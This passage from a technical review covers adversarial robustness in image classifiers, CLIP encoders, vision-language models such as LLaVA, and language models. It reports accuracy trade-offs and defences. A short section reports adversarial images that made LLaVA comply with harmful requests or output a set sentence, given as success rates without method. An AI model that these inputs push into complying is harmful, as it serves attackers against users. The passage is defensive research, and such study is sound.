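| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

The first gains in robustness require only a small loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by six points and lowers clean accuracy by five. On MNIST, with a small budget, robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7% over the same range of weights, and clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point.

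### Mixing two classifiers

Another way to choose a balance is to combine a standard network with a robust one after training. The simplest version takes a weighted average of their probabilities, with weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the standard one. An attacker can usually make the standard network almost certain of a wrong class. The mixture then gives the right answer only if the robust network prefers the correct class by a margin of more than

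(1 − α)/α

For α = 0.8, the required margin is 0.25. The same threshold applies to clean images. If the standard network is certain and right, it corrects the robust network's mistake whenever the robust network's margin for the wrong class over the right one is less than 0.25.

Mixing therefore works well if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. As an invented example, suppose a robust network has 87% clean and 50% robust accuracy. Nine in ten of its correct answers under attack have a margin above 0.25, but only half of its clean mistakes do. If the standard network is certain and right on all the clean images, the mixture reaches 93.5% clean accuracy and keeps 45% robust accuracy. If the robust network were equally confident in both cases, correcting a given share of its clean mistakes would lose the same share of its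 robust accuracy.

MixedNUTS, a method of this kind, transforms the robust network's logits to widen the difference in confidence, without retraining either network. Widening this difference can improve the trade-off across its whole range, whereas changing α only selects a point on it. Testers must attack the mixture as a whole. They must also check for gradient masking, because when the standard network is almost certain of its answer, its probabilities barely change with small changes to the input.

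### Which remedies improve the trade-off

A remedy improves the whole trade-off if it raises clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy, or the reverse. If one rises and the other falls, it may have done no more than a change in the TRADES weight would. This table compares several remedies with their baselines, using AutoAttack at 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 results:

| Change | Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
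|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of PGD training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.9% → 79.7% | 46.7% → 47.6% |
| far more data, larger network | best CIFAR-10 models, 2017 and 2024 | 87.3% → 93.6% | 44.0% → 75.3% |
| *Robust Alignment* added to ReBAT | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.1% → 82.8% | 50.7% → 51.7% |
| tangent method added to PGD training | WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-10 | 81.5% → 83.5% | 35.9% → 36.6% |
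| tangent method added to PGD training | Tiny ImageNet | 49.9% → 53.2% | 25.3% → 25.1% |
| sparse instead of full fine-tuning | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% → 82.6% | 41.2% → 41.6% |
| sparse instead of full fine-tuning | ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.1% → 78.1% | 40.5% → 38.5% |

The TRADES row comes from *Robust Alignment*, which compares it with PGD training under the same conditions. TRADES gains about one point of robust accuracy and loses three of clean accuracy, so here it mainly shifts the balance between the two. Zhang and colleagues reported a clearer advantage. With a weight of 1, their wide network beat Mądry and colleagues' on both clean accuracy (88.6% versus 87.3%) and accuracy under PGD (49.1% versus 47.0%). Different teams produced those networks, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

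Extra data and larger networks improve clean and robust accuracy by far the most, but the leading teams increased data and network size together, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the data alone. In Bunzel's comparisons of networks with the same design, the smallest loss of clean accuracy at this budget was 2.2 points. This suggests that most of the usual eight-point loss is avoidable in practice, although the standard networks may not have been trained on the extra images.

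*Robust Alignment* focuses on images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify. In its experiments, changing the attack strength on these images during training hardly affected robust accuracy, but choosing it well improved clean accuracy. The method therefore uses weaker attacks on them. It also blends attacked versions of two variants of an image, such as two crops, and trains the network to match its output for the blend to its outputs for the clean variants, mixed in the same proportions.

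Adding the new method to ReBAT, a 2023 method that averages the network's weights over the course of training, raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.9, a small but real improvement in the trade-off. Plain weight averaging still has higher clean accuracy, at 83.5%, with 49.9% robust accuracy. Without ReBAT, the new method beat Cons-AT, an earlier method that also compares variants of each image, by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ResNet-18, about the size of the variation between runs.

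Yi, Lai and Li (2026) introduced the tangent method in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*. They assume that photographs lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. An attack can move a picture along this surface or away from it, and they argue that training on pictures far from the surface distorts the classifier's decision boundary for no benefit. They estimate the surface by training a network to compress and reconstruct images. In each batch, they train the classifier on attacked versions of the half that moved furthest along the surface, and on clean versions of the rest.

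They tested the idea on artificial data where the surface is known exactly. Attacking the images with the largest movement along the surface gave higher clean and robust accuracy than attacking those with the smallest, in every setting they tried. On CIFAR-10, the method recovered about a fifth of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, and on Tiny ImageNet about half, with robust accuracy roughly unchanged.

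The CIFAR-10 baseline is weak, though. Its robust accuracy is 35.9%, eleven points below that of the much smaller ResNet-18 in the first row of the table. Yi and colleagues calculate the surface around each training image in advance, so they can't use random crops and flips, and they left them out of the baseline too. Giving up crops and flips to use the method could lower accuracy by more than the method raises it.

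Wang and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning updates only the weights that matter most for resisting attacks, partly in the hope of preserving clean accuracy. On ViT-B, it gains half a point of robust accuracy but loses two and a half points of clean accuracy. On the smaller ViT-S, it does worse on both. With the TRADES loss on ViT-B, it instead gains 0.8 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.3 points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off remains.

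## Do the same limits appear in large pretrained models?

Many current vision systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on hundreds of millions of images rather than for one specific task. Adversarial fine-tuning still lowers these models' clean accuracy, sometimes by more than in ordinary classifiers, but the protection extends to kinds of images that were not in the fine-tuning data. Much larger adversarial training runs appear to avoid most of this drop in accuracy.

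### Fine-tuning CLIP with and without labels

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions, consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a piece of text. Training pulls the embeddings of a picture and its caption together. To classify a picture, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class with the highest score:

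score for class k = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

Here φ(x) is the picture's embedding, ψ(tₖ) is the embedding of the phrase for class k, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled pictures of the classes.

Without a defence, CLIP is as fragile as a small classifier. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that CLIP's average accuracy across 14 datasets falls from 62.03% on clean images to 0.05% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget.

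*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) introduced TeCoA, the first well-known defence. TeCoA treats the scores as logits and applies ordinary adversarial training with cross-entropy loss to ImageNet pictures and class names, updating only the image encoder. Mao and colleagues measured an average gain in robust accuracy of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

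In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two weaknesses in this loss. It uses only the names of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the embeddings of pictures from other classes. It also doesn't depend on the embedding's length. If training changes an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8), every cosine stays the same, but a language model that takes the embedding as input receives different numbers.

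Their method, FARE, needs no labels or text. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and trains the new one to minimise

max over z within ε of x of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖²

PGD searches for the altered picture z whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding of the clean picture, and training then pulls z's embedding back towards that original. In the example above, the change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a loss of 3² + 4² = 25. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small changes to the embedding can't alter the class scores much. If an embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its cosine with any phrase changes by at most 0.1.

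They trained both methods on ImageNet for two epochs with ten-step PGD, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP itself. The last two columns average 13 other datasets:

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
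| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

On datasets other than ImageNet, TeCoA at 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 19 points and FARE by 12. The losses are largest on specialised pictures. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, FARE at 4/255 cuts clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%. TeCoA seems to lose no clean accuracy on ImageNet itself, but it trained on ImageNet's labels and the original CLIP did not, which hides the loss.

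On average, robustness carries over to new datasets surprisingly well. With perturbations of up to 4/255, TeCoA's robust accuracy is about 59% of its clean accuracy, both on ImageNet and on average across other datasets. Results vary widely between datasets, though. FARE's robust accuracy is 74.4% on STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, but 2.6% on a dataset of aircraft models.

FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of medical images. All the fine-tuned encoders score about 50% on its clean images, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31%. FARE's main advantage at this budget is its higher clean accuracy, although it is also more robust than TeCoA against the weaker 2/255 attack.

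### Robust encoders inside vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures or describes them. LLaVA, a widely studied open model, passes CLIP's embeddings to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder with a robust one and left the rest unchanged. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions people wrote and can exceed 100:

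| Encoder and training budget | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

Large pretrained models show the same trade-off, and training against larger perturbations again reduces performance on clean pictures more. FARE works better than TeCoA with a language model because its embeddings stay closer to those the language model was trained on. Both methods also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture. On a test of this problem, where higher scores are better, the original encoder scored 84.5, FARE at 4/255 scored 76.3 and TeCoA scored 72.2.

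Protection was much stronger when the attacker needed LLaVA to produce one exact sentence. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder and in none against the encoders trained at that budget. The protection weakens above the training budget, as it does in classifiers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, repeated the test at 16/255 with 60 attempts per model, and the attack succeeded 65% of the time against FARE and 26.7% against TeCoA. They suspect that TeCoA does better partly because LLaVA relies less on the picture with TeCoA's encoder, which also makes its captions worse.

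Schlarmann and colleagues found that robust encoders gave some protection well beyond the training budget against images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder. With the robust encoders it gave 14 or 15, about as many as without an attack. At 64/255, the counts rose to 36 and 23, respectively. They caution that better attacks may reduce this benefit.

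### Adversarial training from the start

Several recent methods refine CLIP's fine-tuning. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) train one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's. Extra loss terms keep the two encoders' outputs on clean images similar, and the final model is a running average of both sets of weights. They report that it beats either method alone. The gains from such combinations can be small. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that its method improves on FARE in LLaVA at 8/255 by 1.8 CIDEr points and 1.4 percentage points in question-answering accuracy.

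Far larger gains came from adversarial training on web-scale data. Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP model called ΔCLIP from scratch, computing attacks on the images throughout. It saw about 5.8 billion training samples, first as small images with two-step PGD, then as larger ones with three and four steps. The table compares it with fine-tuned models in the same tests. The last two columns average nine datasets unrelated to ImageNet:

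| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original CLIP | 76.6% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

ΔCLIP's robust accuracy on ImageNet is only about two points below that of the best ImageNet classifier on RobustBench, even though it classifies ImageNet images zero-shot. It also matches the original CLIP on clean images from the nine other datasets. This is the best evidence that the large losses in clean accuracy of TeCoA and FARE come mostly from brief training on a narrow dataset. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that these losses occur because fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet.

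The comparison doesn't show that ΔCLIP became robust without losing accuracy on clean images, because it is larger than the other models in the table and was trained on a different collection of over a billion images with partly rewritten captions. A standard model of the same size, trained on the same data, would probably score higher on clean images. ΔCLIP also performs poorly on satellite images, scoring 37.8% on clean ones and 5.0% on attacked ones.

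The robust accuracy figures may be somewhat too high as well. Wang and colleagues used two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack but no gradient-free method such as Square Attack. On a dataset of car models, ΔCLIP's accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 88.0% under attack, a small enough drop to warrant a check for gradient masking.

With ΔCLIP as its image encoder, LLaVA scored 120.1 on captioning clean images, compared with 121.7 with the original encoder. Under a 4/255 attack it scored 100.1, nearly twice the 52.8 it scored with FARE. Wang and colleagues then trained the whole vision-language model on images attacked at 8/255. Its question-answering accuracy rose from 41.1% to 52.4% under an 8/255 attack but fell from 74.8% to 69.5% on clean images, so the trade-off reappeared in the second stage of training.

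A LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder stopped working altogether after the second stage. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) also found that adversarial training made a non-robust LLaVA worse on both clean and attacked images. When the model started with a robust encoder, the same training added an average of 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points of question-answering accuracy under attack.

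Malik and colleagues also tested which robust encoders suit a vision-language model. They fitted a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's embeddings, then measured zero-shot accuracy under attack. Encoders adversarially trained on web-scale images and text did well, while those trained only on ImageNet did much worse. LLaVA trained with the web-scale encoders beat versions with swapped-in encoders such as FARE by an average of 28 CIDEr points on captioning and 11.7 percentage points on question answering. Robustness learned from ImageNet alone therefore covers a narrow range of subjects, and broader data seems to widen it.

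They also found a defence that needs less compute. Randomly transforming each image before a standard LLaVA processes it raised the model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. But the attacker in this test didn't know about the transformations. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated similar random defences in classifiers, so the result is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who knows the defence.

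### Everyday edits

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary edits change the embeddings of six foundation models, four versions of CLIP and two of DINO v2, a Meta model trained on images without captions. For each picture, the researchers applied one type of edit at several strengths and found the smallest ball that contains all the resulting embeddings. A radius of 0 means the edit has no effect, and 1 is the worst possible value. The average radius for JPEG compression of ImageNet pictures was 0.084 for a large CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINO v2 model of the same size.

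They conclude that the models are generally not robust. The loss of accuracy on ImageNet is often modest, though:

| Edit | CLIP, zero-shot | DINO v2 with a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| fog | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| frosted-glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

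Accuracy fell by an average of 4.5 points for CLIP and 1.9 for DINO v2 across all nine edits. The edits are much milder than those in ImageNet-C, with Gaussian noise at most about a quarter as strong. Larger models weren't consistently more stable, since the larger CLIP models had less stable embeddings than the smaller ones, while the larger DINO v2 model had more stable ones.

To make CLIP more robust, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet pictures with JPEG compression. Their loss has two parts:

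L = −cos(f′(x), f′(P(x))) − λ · cos(f(x), f′(x))

Here f is the original encoder, f′ the new one and P(x) the compressed picture. The first part rewards the new encoder for giving a picture and its compressed copy similar embeddings, and the second for staying close to the original encoder on clean pictures. Without the second part, the encoder can give every picture the same embedding, which is perfectly stable and useless. The effect of λ on ImageNet was:

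| Weight λ | Radius under JPEG compression | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31% |

With λ = 1, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point, a small loss similar to those from distortion fine-tuning in smaller networks and in the ViT-B/16 study of blur and noise. The improvement was also modest, and Liu and colleagues demonstrate it for the stability of the embeddings rather than for accuracy on compressed images. Compression had lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned and tested on the same edit, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit extends to other edits.

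### Corruptions in current vision-language models

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three strengths, for 133 settings in all. Their main results cover nine of the models. They also removed the pictures entirely, to see how many questions a model could answer from the text alone. The table shows results on MMBench, a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on the pictures:

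| Model | Clean | No picture | Average loss, in points | Largest loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 43.0% | 1.7 | 29.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 40.0% | 2.1 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 41.2% | 2.8 | 32.1 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 41.4% | 3.5 | 30.5 |

The models perform well under most alterations but very badly under a few. Saxena and colleagues describe them as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Elastic distortion and enlarging the image by resampling caused the largest losses. Even the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Turning the image upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest strength.

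The same pattern was much less clear on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of expert knowledge. Having the images raised the models' scores by only 7 to 17 points, so corrupting the images had less room to lower them. One model even scored slightly higher on average with altered images, probably by chance, since the test used only 532 questions.

Saxena and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models on corruptions, so their results don't measure how narrow the benefits of that method are or what downsides it has. They do show that broad pretraining leaves large gaps in robustness. Such models already handle noise and JPEG compression well, so fine-tuning on those corruptions wouldn't target the gaps. The largest model tested has 30 billion weights, so the gaps may differ in the largest commercial models.

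### Is the pattern specific to images?

Language models also face both kinds of altered input: text crafted by an attacker to cause a wrong answer, and ordinary text with typing errors or missing words. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied the first kind on text-classification tasks, using language models of many sizes. Larger models were not reliably more robust without adversarial training. When trained adversarially, they needed fewer adversarial examples than smaller models to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total.

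Howe and colleagues found that protection extends only partly to attacks that differ from the training attack, though it extends further in larger models. Attackers kept the advantage at every size tested, because they could cancel the benefit of extra training with a smaller increase in computation than the defender's. Extrapolating the trends suggests that much larger models might eventually reverse this.

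Garg and Beck (2026) studied accidental damage in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They trained a small transformer with four million weights to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then fine-tuned copies of it on sequences with a fixed share of the numbers replaced by zeros. The original model's accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted. The copy fine-tuned on half-corrupted sequences fell that far only when 90% were corrupted, and its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed, from 99.9% to 99.7%.

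Heavier corruption in training made the results worse. Fine-tuning with 70% of the numbers replaced gave a smaller gain in robustness and lowered clean accuracy to 92.2%. With 90% replaced, clean accuracy fell to 60.0%. VGG16 similarly lost accuracy on sharp images when Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned it only on blurred ones. Half-corrupted sequences may avoid this problem because they still contain many correct numbers.

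Garg and Beck also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on damaged English text. Robustness generally improved, but no single level of corruption worked best. The gains were clearest when the model had to find an answer in a passage, and when the damage consisted of misspelled, replaced or missing words. They were smaller and less consistent on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. The original model already handled irrelevant added sentences well, so there was little room for improvement. The results on natural text therefore show some of the unevenness found with images, while the simplicity of the task seems to explain much of the near-perfect result on number sequences.
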